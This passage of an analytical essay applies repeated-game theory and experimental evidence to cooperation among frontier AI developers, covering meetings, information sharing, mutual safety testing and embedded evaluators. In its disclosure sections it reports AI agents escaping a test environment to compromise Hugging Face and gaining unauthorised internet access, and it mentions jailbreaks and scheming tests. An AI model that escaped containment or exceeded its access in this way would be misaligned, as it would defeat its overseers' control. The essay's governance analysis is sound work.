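| 0 | 20% | 54% |
| −1 | 33% | 40% |
| −15 | 80% | 0% |

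The four rows come from different laboratories, and only 20 people played the last game, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. But the threshold for δ is 0.5 in every row, so it cannot explain the pattern. For AI developers, this means that protecting a company that is careful alone would help about as much as a longer horizon, because raising S from 0 to 0.5 lowers p* as much as raising δ from 0.75 to 0.83.

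The measure leaves much unexplained. In the game with S = 0, a one-in-five chance of meeting a cooperator was enough to make cooperation worthwhile, yet nearly half of players defected. This is partly because players base their expectations on the partners they happen to meet. In the pooled data, players whose last partner had cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round with their next partner. Groups playing under identical rules can therefore move toward either cooperation or defection. In the 2011 experiment, nine sessions used games in which cooperation was risk dominant. First-round cooperation rose between the first and last match in six of them and fell in three. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko still consider it unclear what exactly determines cooperation in such games.

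### When players know the last round

Players who know which round is the last usually don't defect from the start, although backward induction predicts that they will. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 matches of either four or eight rounds. Some students faced "easy" payoffs, with a small temptation to defect and a small loss from cooperating alone, and others faced "difficult" payoffs, where both were larger.

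For a game of H rounds, the risk measure is the same as before with H − 1 in place of δ/(1 − δ). Ten rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a p* of 6 per cent, the same as at δ = 0.9. By this measure, starting to cooperate is as risky in a race of ten known generations as in an open-ended race with ten expected ones, even though backward induction rules out cooperation only when the length is known. Embrey and colleagues tested the measure by choosing payoffs that gave the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game the same p*. First-round cooperation was similar in both, mostly between 40 and 60 per cent. So longer games seem to encourage cooperation because they make it less risky to try, rather than because people fail to reason back through more rounds.

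Cooperation did unravel from the end, but slowly. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation climbed to almost 90 per cent while last-round cooperation fell towards zero. Students learned to cooperate up to some chosen round and then defect, and the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten matches played. Cooperation unravelled much faster in the difficult four-round game, where first-round cooperation soon dropped to about 20 per cent. When Embrey and colleagues simulated further play from the students' estimated learning habits, early-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game survived 1,000 matches, though it was still declining.

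In an experiment by Andrew Mao and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays. Cooperation mostly stabilised after the first week, because about 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them money. If enough is at stake in the rounds before the AI race ends, an expected end may therefore reduce cooperation later and less completely than backward induction implies.

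### When players misread each other

In all of these games, each player sees exactly what the other did. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber removed that certainty in a 2012 experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette summarise in their survey. In most versions, each choice had a one in eight chance of being switched to its opposite, and players saw only the other's choice after any switch. Two people following the permanent trigger strategy would stop cooperating after about four rounds on average, even though neither had meant to defect.

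Players adapted to errors by using more lenient or forgiving strategies. Some waited for two or three apparent defections before retaliating, and others retaliated but later returned to cooperation. These strategies accounted for 74 per cent of play with errors, compared with 47 per cent without them. First-round cooperation was at least about as high as one would expect without errors.

Such tolerance has limits. Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama gave each player a private signal of the other's choice in a game with a δ of 0.967. Players cooperated in 78 per cent of first rounds when the signals were right 90 per cent of the time, but in 44 per cent when the signals were right 60 per cent of the time. The lower rate is about what the survey's estimates predict for a one-shot game with those payoffs. If developers' evidence about each other's testing is little better than a coin toss,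 a long horizon may do almost nothing to encourage cooperation.

Players also cooperate more when they learn afterwards which bad outcomes were accidents. In an experiment, Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder sometimes replaced both players' payoffs with the payoff for being exploited. Players cooperated 68 per cent of the time when they were later told about these interventions, and 21 per cent when they were not. Only 16 people took part, so the result is suggestive at best, but the situation closely resembles a developer explaining a safety incident to its rivals.

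### More than two players

Most experiments on larger groups have people play in pairs but change the pairs after every round, so a defector rarely meets the same victim in the next one. John Duffy and Jack Ochs used a δ of 0.9 and found 55 per cent cooperation in fixed pairs and 6 per cent with changing partners, according to figures Dal Bó cites from an early version of their paper. Groups of 6 cooperated no more than groups of 14. In theory, players could have deterred defection by defecting after seeing anyone else defect, so that it spread back to the person who started it, but few relied on this.

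Knowing who did what makes a considerable difference to cooperation. In *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Camera and Casari put people in groups of four with a δ of 0.95. By the last match, cooperation was higher when everyone could see who had taken each action than when they saw the same actions without names. When names were shown, players who met a new partner in the second round cooperated 89 per cent of the time if that partner had cooperated with someone else in the first round, and 62 per cent if the partner had defected. When they met the same partner again, the figures were 96 and 40 per cent. Players therefore punished defection against others, but less than defection against themselves.

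Frontier developers are few and know each other by name, which puts them closer to this last setting than to groups of strangers. But they all compete at once rather than in pairs, as sellers did in some groups in an older experiment by Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel. Sellers chose how much to produce without knowing how many rounds there would be. Some pairs cooperated, while groups of three did not. The experimenters did not control what sellers believed about when the game would end, so we can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of expectations about δ.

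### From students to AI companies

The students in the 2011 experiment earned between $16 and $43. Larger stakes alone need not change the result, because multiplying every payoff by a billion leaves the threshold and p* unchanged. But the payoffs may not grow in proportion. A student who cooperates alone loses a few cents, while a company that delays a model as its rivals release theirs might lose its funding and never recover. Its position would be closer to the game with S = −15, in which nobody cooperated.

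Who the players are seems to matter less than one might fear. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that gender, economic training, altruism or attitudes to risk affect cooperation when the horizon is long enough to support it. In one survey, most participants said they cooperated mainly to earn the most points in the long run, a motive that companies share. In an experiment like Camera and Casari's, university staff cooperated less than students, but still more than one would expect in one-shot games.

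Companies also make decisions through boards and executives, under pressure from investors who may be more or less patient than they are. The closest laboratory evidence comes from John Kagel and Peter McGee, who had teams of two agree on each move in games with a known last round. According to Embrey and colleagues, teams defected earlier than individuals and their cooperation unravelled faster, but it did not disappear. In their recorded discussions, the teams tried to guess when the other side would defect and planned to defect one round earlier. A board discussing when a rival will abandon its commitments could easily reason the same way.

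Most of these games keep the same payoffs throughout, so they don't imitate a growing prize well. Christian Rojas came closer with a market game in which demand varied from round to round. Players cooperated less when they learned that demand would be high, which made defecting more tempting, and more when demand fell again. In an AI race, the temptation may rise without falling again. Andrew Kloosterman also found that people's first choices depended on how likely later payoffs were to favour cooperation. Developers who expect the prize to grow may therefore become less cooperative before it does.

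Practice may be the largest difference between the players in these experiments and AI developers. The strong response to δ in the pooled data comes from people who had already played several complete matches under the same rules, while AI developers are in their first. Their executives' experience of other rivalries may partly make up for this, but they cannot finish an AI race, see what they lost by defecting, and start again with a new partner.

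## Regular meetings and joint work between developers

AI developers cannot rerun their race, but regular contact can divide it into more rounds. If rivals react only to each other's finished models, each may have one chance a year to respond, and meeting regularly can shorten that interval. Overcoming Bias' *Continuous Cooperation* points out that it is hard to make people care more about the future and often much easier to make them interact more frequently.

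If two developers agree to meet every month and report what they have trained, tested and postponed, each knows when it will next have to account for its conduct. They can also make commitments one month at a time, so neither has to trust the other for a whole year. If one releases a model sooner than expected, the other can ask why before it retaliates, and may learn that the tests began early. After several months, attendees also have some idea of whose word they can trust.

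None of this binds anybody. A developer that has cut its tests can come to every meeting with a plausible explanation.

### One yearly promise or twelve monthly ones

Suppose the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are totals for a year. If two developers agree to a year of restraint and neither can respond until the year is over, a cheater gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Suppose instead that the year has twelve monthly rounds, each with a twelfth of the payoffs, and that a developer stops cooperating the month after its rival cheats.

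| When cheating starts | Cheater's total for the year | Rival's total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| June | 2.17 | 1.75 |
| November | 3 | 2.58 |
| December | 3.17 | 2.75 |
| Never | 3 | 3 |

A developer that cheats in January now loses more than half of what it would otherwise have earned, because it gains for one month and gives up eleven months of mutual restraint. Its rival is also much safer than under the yearly promise.

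A developer still gains by cheating in December, because the other has no later month in which to respond. If both know that the arrangement ends with the year, each expects the other to cheat in December and so has no reason to hold back in November, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month (backward induction). Smaller steps reduce the gain from cheating at the end but do not remove it.

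The remedy is to keep the relationship going, for example by always agreeing on next year's meetings before this year's run out. If a payoff a year away is worth half as much as one today, the monthly discount factor δ is about 0.94. With monthly rounds, cheating in any month then gains 0.17 points but gives up later cooperation worth about 2.8. With yearly rounds and the same yearly discounting, the gain and the loss are both 2.

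The example assumes that the other developer responds within a month. If the response takes three months, a developer gains by cheating from August onwards. The example also assumes that the gain from cheating comes in monthly portions, which is not always true of AI development. A developer that secretly starts a large training run may gain an advantage that its rivals cannot undo. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares successive model releases to the rounds of a repeated game, but adds that a close race is more like simultaneous play, in which each developer commits before it sees what the other chose. Meetings are therefore likely to do more good shortly before decisions that are hard to reverse than on fixed dates that fall after them.

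Frequent contact can also delay an agreement. Torges notes that when parties want to coordinate but prefer different arrangements, repeated interaction gives each a reason to hold out for its own. Two developers might both want a common testing standard, but each might insist on the one closest to its existing practice because it loses less by waiting when they will meet again next month.

### Experiments with fast responses

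Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested the effect of response time. Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 60 seconds, then changed partners and played again. The experiment had three versions, with the same total at stake in each. In the first, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and saw each other's choices immediately. In the second, the minute was divided into eight steps, and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each step. In the third, they made a single choice.

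Players each earned 10 points when both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector got 14 or 18 points and the cooperator got 0. If both defected, each got 4 or 8. The table shows how much of the minute the median pair spent in mutual cooperation, once players had some practice.

| Temptation | Mutual defection | Free switching | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
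| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from 2 to 60, using the payoffs in the second row. With two or four steps, cooperation never became established. It rose almost in a straight line as the steps became shorter, and with sixty one-second steps it came close to the level under free switching.

The players knew that the game ended after 60 seconds, so backward induction predicts constant defection in every version. Friedman and Oprea explain the result by how little a player loses by ignoring that logic. Let τ be the fraction of the game that a player needs to respond, x the temptation and y the payoff for mutual defection. A player who cooperates until the other defects loses at most (x + y − 10)τ, compared with one who times a defection perfectly. With the payoffs in the second row, this is 1.5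 points in the eight-step game and 0.12 points under free switching, where τ was about 0.01. A player who defects much too early loses far more. A player who does not mind losing about a tenth of a point therefore has little reason to defect first.

Under some further assumptions, the median share of time in mutual cooperation should be

1 − √2xτ / (10 − y)

which fitted most of the results closely. With the payoffs from the monthly example, rescaled to match, the formula gives 12 per cent for quarterly steps, 71 per cent for monthly ones and 93 per cent for weekly ones. It describes students in one-minute games, so these figures only illustrate how much the length of a step might matter.

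Nearly half of the players under free switching never broke off mutual cooperation, and those who did typically waited until the last three seconds. When a player defected before the last ten seconds, the pair returned to mutual cooperation 85 per cent of the time.

The students needed about 0.6 seconds to respond to a defection that they could see perfectly. Developers also need time to find out what a rival has done, decide how to react and change course, so meeting every month does not guarantee that they can respond that often. Fast responses have also affected real companies. Friedman and Oprea cite a computer system from the early 1990s that let airlines change their fares quickly and watch their competitors' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion.

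### Starting small

A small first step also lets a developer find out what kind of rival it faces while risking less. In the monthly example, a developer that cooperates with a rival that always defects loses a twelfth of a point before it can stop, compared with a full point under the yearly promise. Likewise, when Friedman and Oprea's players could switch moves freely, offering to cooperate with a partner who was defecting nearly always cost them less than a cent. The computer chose the starting moves at random, and 95 per cent of the pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation reached it, half of them within three seconds.

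Once small steps have worked, the parties can raise the stakes. Two developers might begin by exchanging test methods, then test each other's released models, then their unreleased ones, and only later agree to delay a model. If all four payoffs grow by a factor g each round, the future is worth more relative to the present, and the condition for cooperation becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / [g(T − P)]

If the usual payoffs grow by 20 per cent a round, the threshold for cooperation falls from 0.5 to about 0.42. A growing prize for winning the race, by contrast, raises the temptation to defect without raising the reward for restraint.

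The advantage lasts only as long as the stakes keep growing. If both developers know that growth will stop and that δ will then be below 0.5, they will expect cooperation to fail at that point, which removes the reason to cooperate in earlier rounds too. A rival may also cooperate while the stakes are low so that it can cheat when they are high, so a year of punctual reports on test methods is weak evidence that a company will keep a promise to delay its best model.

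### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by its industry members, is the main standing organisation through which frontier developers meet. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety, and intends to contribute.

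The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes bi-monthly working groups on biological risks, which informed three short papers. One of these identifies an emerging consensus on when a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Other papers cover computer security and the frameworks that companies use to manage severe risks. Forum members also helped fund research grants, with $4 million awarded to 12 recipients in the first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in the second. One project produced a 322-question test of whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

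The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The framework combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Comments are open until 21 December 2026.

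Common definitions like these can support cooperation, because developers that measure risks the same way are less likely to mistake an honest difference for cheating. But there is little evidence that the Forum has made its members more cautious. In its annual report, the Forum says it played a key role in pioneering the risk frameworks, although Anthropic and OpenAI had each published one in 2023, before the Forum's papers on the subject. The report gives no example of a member delaying or withholding a model because of the Forum's work.

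The choice of people may limit what the meetings can achieve. Most of the six board members listed in the annual report worked on policy, governance or public affairs. They can build trust with each other, but a company's restraint depends on the executives who decide when to train and release its models. The Forum is also small, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

### Testing each other's models

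In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly released models. Each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could complete its tests, and both published their results in August. Anthropic wanted the exercise to help establish best practices for such tests (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said in an interview that this kind of collaboration was increasingly important (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*).

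OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were somewhat more vulnerable to jailbreaks than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while the OpenAI models refused less often and made up more. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on tests for scheming.

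Anthropic found none of OpenAI's models seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Each company took a small risk by cooperating in the exercise, since it gave a competitor the chance to publicise its faults. An effect on the models is harder to find. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5, which resisted misuse better and flattered users less. The tests covered only released models, so no launch depended on them.

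The two companies have not made testing each other's models a regular practice. They later came close to another agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contracts stage before the companies dropped it. A single exchange with no date for the next does little to enlarge the shadow of the future. A commitment to test every new generation of models would do more, because each company would know that its rival would soon examine its models again.

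Outside evaluators could provide some of that continuity by testing every company's models year after year. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both expanding their work with such evaluators in the autumn of 2026, though there were doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

### The AI summits

Governments have also brought developers together at international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Participants include governments and companies outside the Forum, such as Chinese developers. But the gaps between summits grew from six months to nine and then twelve, and each host sets its own agenda.

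A yearly summit resembles the yearly promise in the example above. If a developer abandons an understanding in March, the others may not discuss it at a summit until the following February. The summits' direct effect on behaviour is also hard to trace. At a Frontier Model Forum side event in Paris, participants exchanged views on the components of risk frameworks and steps towards common global standards. Companies have made more specific pledges at summits, but whether they keep them depends mainly on what happens between meetings.

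### The contacts of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release.

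Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, and that OpenAI had paused some work. Neither company was stopping altogether, and both had their own reasons to slow down. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests. These incidents may have led both companies to slow down without any cooperation between them. Better evidence of cooperation would be a company that stayed cautious after its own worries had eased, because its rivals were doing the same.

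The talks have continued. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hoped to launch the standards body by early 2027.

### Absent companies and changing staff

When only three developers hold talks, the others remain free to gain from their restraint. Meta had a seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The Straits Times reported that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". The six companies on the Forum's board in its 2025 report included neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer. A participant risks more by slowing down when the absent companies are more capable.

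Familiarity does not always produce trust. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it. Players in Camera and Casari's experiment punished defection most when it was against them. Executives with a grievance may similarly be slow to cooperate again, however often they meet.

Understandings that depend on personal relationships can also be lost when people change jobs. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that one of its top safety and policy executives was leaving, and several former employees had already moved to Anthropic (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). In the same month, the director of the US government's AI testing centre resigned after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). If each of two counterparts has a 30 per cent chance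 of leaving within a year, independently of the other, the chance that both stay is only 49 per cent, so an understanding that exists only between them is slightly more likely than not to disappear within the year.

The relationship between companies depends less on any one person when they keep written records and several people at each company are in contact. Staff who move to a competitor may also help, because they know how their former colleagues work and can tell a real change of policy from a misunderstanding. The Forum has kept some of the same people. Its board members from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI in the 2025 report were still speaking for their companies when it released the jailbreak framework.

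## Information sharing and the detection of broken agreements

A developer cannot respond to a broken promise it has not discovered, however well it knows the other developer. The prospect of a response deters cheating only if a company tempted to cheat expects the others to find out soon enough for the resulting loss to matter.

### How late discovery raises the threshold

The detection lag, k, is the number of rounds between a defection and its discovery by the others. The basic model sets k at 1, so a developer that cheats gets T once before its rival responds. If discovery takes k rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them and P ever after, which is worth

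[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is still worth R / (1 − δ). It is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), or

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right side is the old threshold, which is 0.5 when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each extra round of delay makes the left side smaller because δ is below 1.

| Detection lag (k) | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
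| 1 round | 0.50 |
| 2 rounds | 0.71 |
| 4 rounds | 0.84 |
| 8 rounds | 0.92 |

The company in the earlier example, which sees an 80 per cent chance of a next round, has a δ of 0.72. A developer with that δ would keep its word if a breach took two model generations to discover, but not if it took three.

Dividing the year into more rounds does not deter cheating if discovery takes just as long. If a payoff a year away is worth half as much as one today, cheating that stays hidden for a year breaks even whether that year contains one round or twelve.

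Rivals may also miss a breach altogether. If cheating in any round has a probability q of coming to light before the next one, the cheater gains T − R for certain but loses the later cooperation only with probability q. Cooperation then requires

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / [(R − P)δ]

Inspections have to be more thorough when developers care less about the future. At a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, so occasional spot checks would do. At 0.6, the chance must be 67 per cent.

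### When honest developers look like cheats

In the cases discussed so far, rivals may detect cheating late or not at all, but they never mistake compliance for cheating. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied what happens when they can make that mistake. Their example is a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when someone overproduces but also when demand is weak.

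In their model, when the price falls below an agreed trigger level, the firms treat it as a sign of cheating, compete freely for a fixed number of periods, and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes all the price wars. The firms know this but have to fight them anyway, because if they excused low prices, any firm could safely overproduce.

For AI developers, an unexpectedly early release is rather like a low price. A rival that launches a model three months ahead of schedule may have cut its tests, or it may have found a faster way to train. Suppose that a false alarm occurs in a fraction f of rounds when both developers are careful, and that cheating raises the alarm with probability q. After any alarm, both stop cooperating for N rounds and then start again. With the usual payoffs, this deters cheating if

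δ + δ² + … + δ^N ≥ 1 / (q − 2f)

The table applies this at a δ of 0.9. Without any alarms, each developer would average 3 points a round.

| False alarms (f) | Cheating detected (q) | Shortest punishment that deters | Average payoff | Average payoff if punishment is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 2 rounds | 2.93 | 2.69 |
| 10% | 90% | 2 rounds | 2.71 | 2.05 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 rounds | 2.24 | 1.71 |
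| 30% | 70% | None | – | – |

Forgiveness reduces the loss from false alarms because the developers return to cooperation after each mistake. It can only reduce the loss so far, since a single round of punishment would not deter cheating in any of these cases. Better data reduces the loss further by making mistakes rarer. In the last row, the evidence is so poor that even permanent retaliation fails to deter cheating, because an honest developer can expect to lose cooperation soon anyway and gives up little by cheating first.

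In Green and Porter's model of collusion, all firms see the same market price. AI developers form private impressions of each other's conduct, so one may retaliate without the other knowing why. This is a reason for developers to agree beforehand on what counts as evidence of a breach and who will collect it.

### Which information companies want to share

Companies can share information about threats and vulnerabilities, their own safety incidents, and whether they have kept their promises. Their incentives to share differ a good deal among the three.

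Sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities is mostly in a company's own interest. A criminal who finds a way past one model's safeguards may try it on others, and a company that passes on a warning this month can hope for one in return. The company loses little by sharing, since a rival that fixes the same flaw gains no lead. Some companies may receive more warnings than they share, but that does limited damage.

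Information about incidents is harder to share because the company that publishes an account of what went wrong risks lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, while other developers can learn from it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear such consequences. It recommends voluntary channels for near misses and minor incidents, and a separate legal duty to report serious ones to a public authority. If telling other companies about a near miss automatically triggered the legal duty, companies would share less. This is a sound point, though the Forum's members would also benefit from a narrow duty.

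A trigger strategy depends directly only on information about compliance, which a company that has broken its promise wants to hide. If compliance were easy to prove, companies that had kept their promises would prove it, and rivals could treat silence as an admission. But an honest company may also stay silent to protect its trade secrets, because the records that would show how it trained and tested a model contain them. As long as that reason is believable, a company that has broken its promise can give it too.

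### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main formal arrangement among developers, the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed in March 2025, deals mainly with threats and vulnerabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary and restricted to members. It covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
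- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about the likely attackers;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, or to act autonomously.

A company that receives such information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, which include evaluating models, improving safeguards, detecting misuse and preparing for incidents.

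Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols under an information-sharing agreement, according to the Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but gives no example of one.

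Outsiders cannot check much of this. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know whether or how members enforce it. Legal uncertainty may also limit what members exchange. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

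In 2026 the companies also began using the Forum to counter a threat to their business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole told Congress that this transfers the stronger model's capabilities but not its safeguards, so the practice is a safety problem too. Cooperation is also easy in this case because all three companies lose from the copying and none has to reveal anything about its own conduct.

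None of the agreement's categories covers whether a member tested a model for as long as it had promised, so the agreement does not help members detect broken promises sooner. It might still help deter them, because a member would lose access to the others' information if they stopped sharing. But cutting off a careless company from warnings about jailbreaks would make its models easier to misuse, which would harm the public as well as the company.

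### Disclosing incidents

The most informative disclosures of 2026 were public. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The best known is an escape from a test environment that reached Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's disclosure led its rival Anthropic to review its own tests, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Anthropic found transcripts suggesting that its models might have had internet access when they should not have, and it halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. Without OpenAI's account, Anthropic might have discovered the problem much later. Amodei has since urged every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

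However, a published incident is poor evidence of cheating. It may result from carelessness or from a fault that no one could have foreseen, and a company that looks harder for incidents will find more. If rivals and regulators punish whoever reports the most, they give companies a reason to look less. Counting published incidents would also favour a company that publishes none. It is fairer to judge a company by whether it reported an incident promptly and fixed the cause, but only someone with access to its internal records can check this.

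### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began to give outsiders such access in the autumn of 2026. It plans to host embedded evaluators, who come from independent organisations and work inside the company. In Amodei's proposal, they verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the training process and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

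Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like" and also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture's work includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff.

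Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies could considerably shorten the time it takes to detect a broken agreement. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If evaluators reliably noticed and reported a breach within three months, cheating would not benefit even a company that values next year's payoffs at half of this year's. That company could be deterred even if detection and reporting took up to a year.

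The evaluators' reports are useful to rivals only if the company cannot suppress them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic for METR under earlier terms that let the company veto publication, although it made no redactions. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that under the new terms Anthropic has no veto but can still remove confidential information.

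METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. A rival reading the assessment cannot check most of the reasoning, so it has to rely on METR's judgment.

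The evaluators' independence therefore matters. Anthropic accepts that they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company has a reason to be gentle if it depends on the company's goodwill for access. METR acknowledged this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with several companies. To preserve its working relationships, it let companies drop out without public notice and objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

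One company's openness does little to reassure its rivals about the other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's pledge, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise because the evaluators do not get employee-level access.

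Apollo's six-person team has four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Once a fixed-term assessment ends, a company is free to cut its precautions unless another assessment follows.

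Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which is one of five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Common rules would settle some of the terms that companies currently negotiate for themselves. When Anthropic announced its work with Accenture, there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no established way to pay for them.

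### When knowing more makes a race riskier

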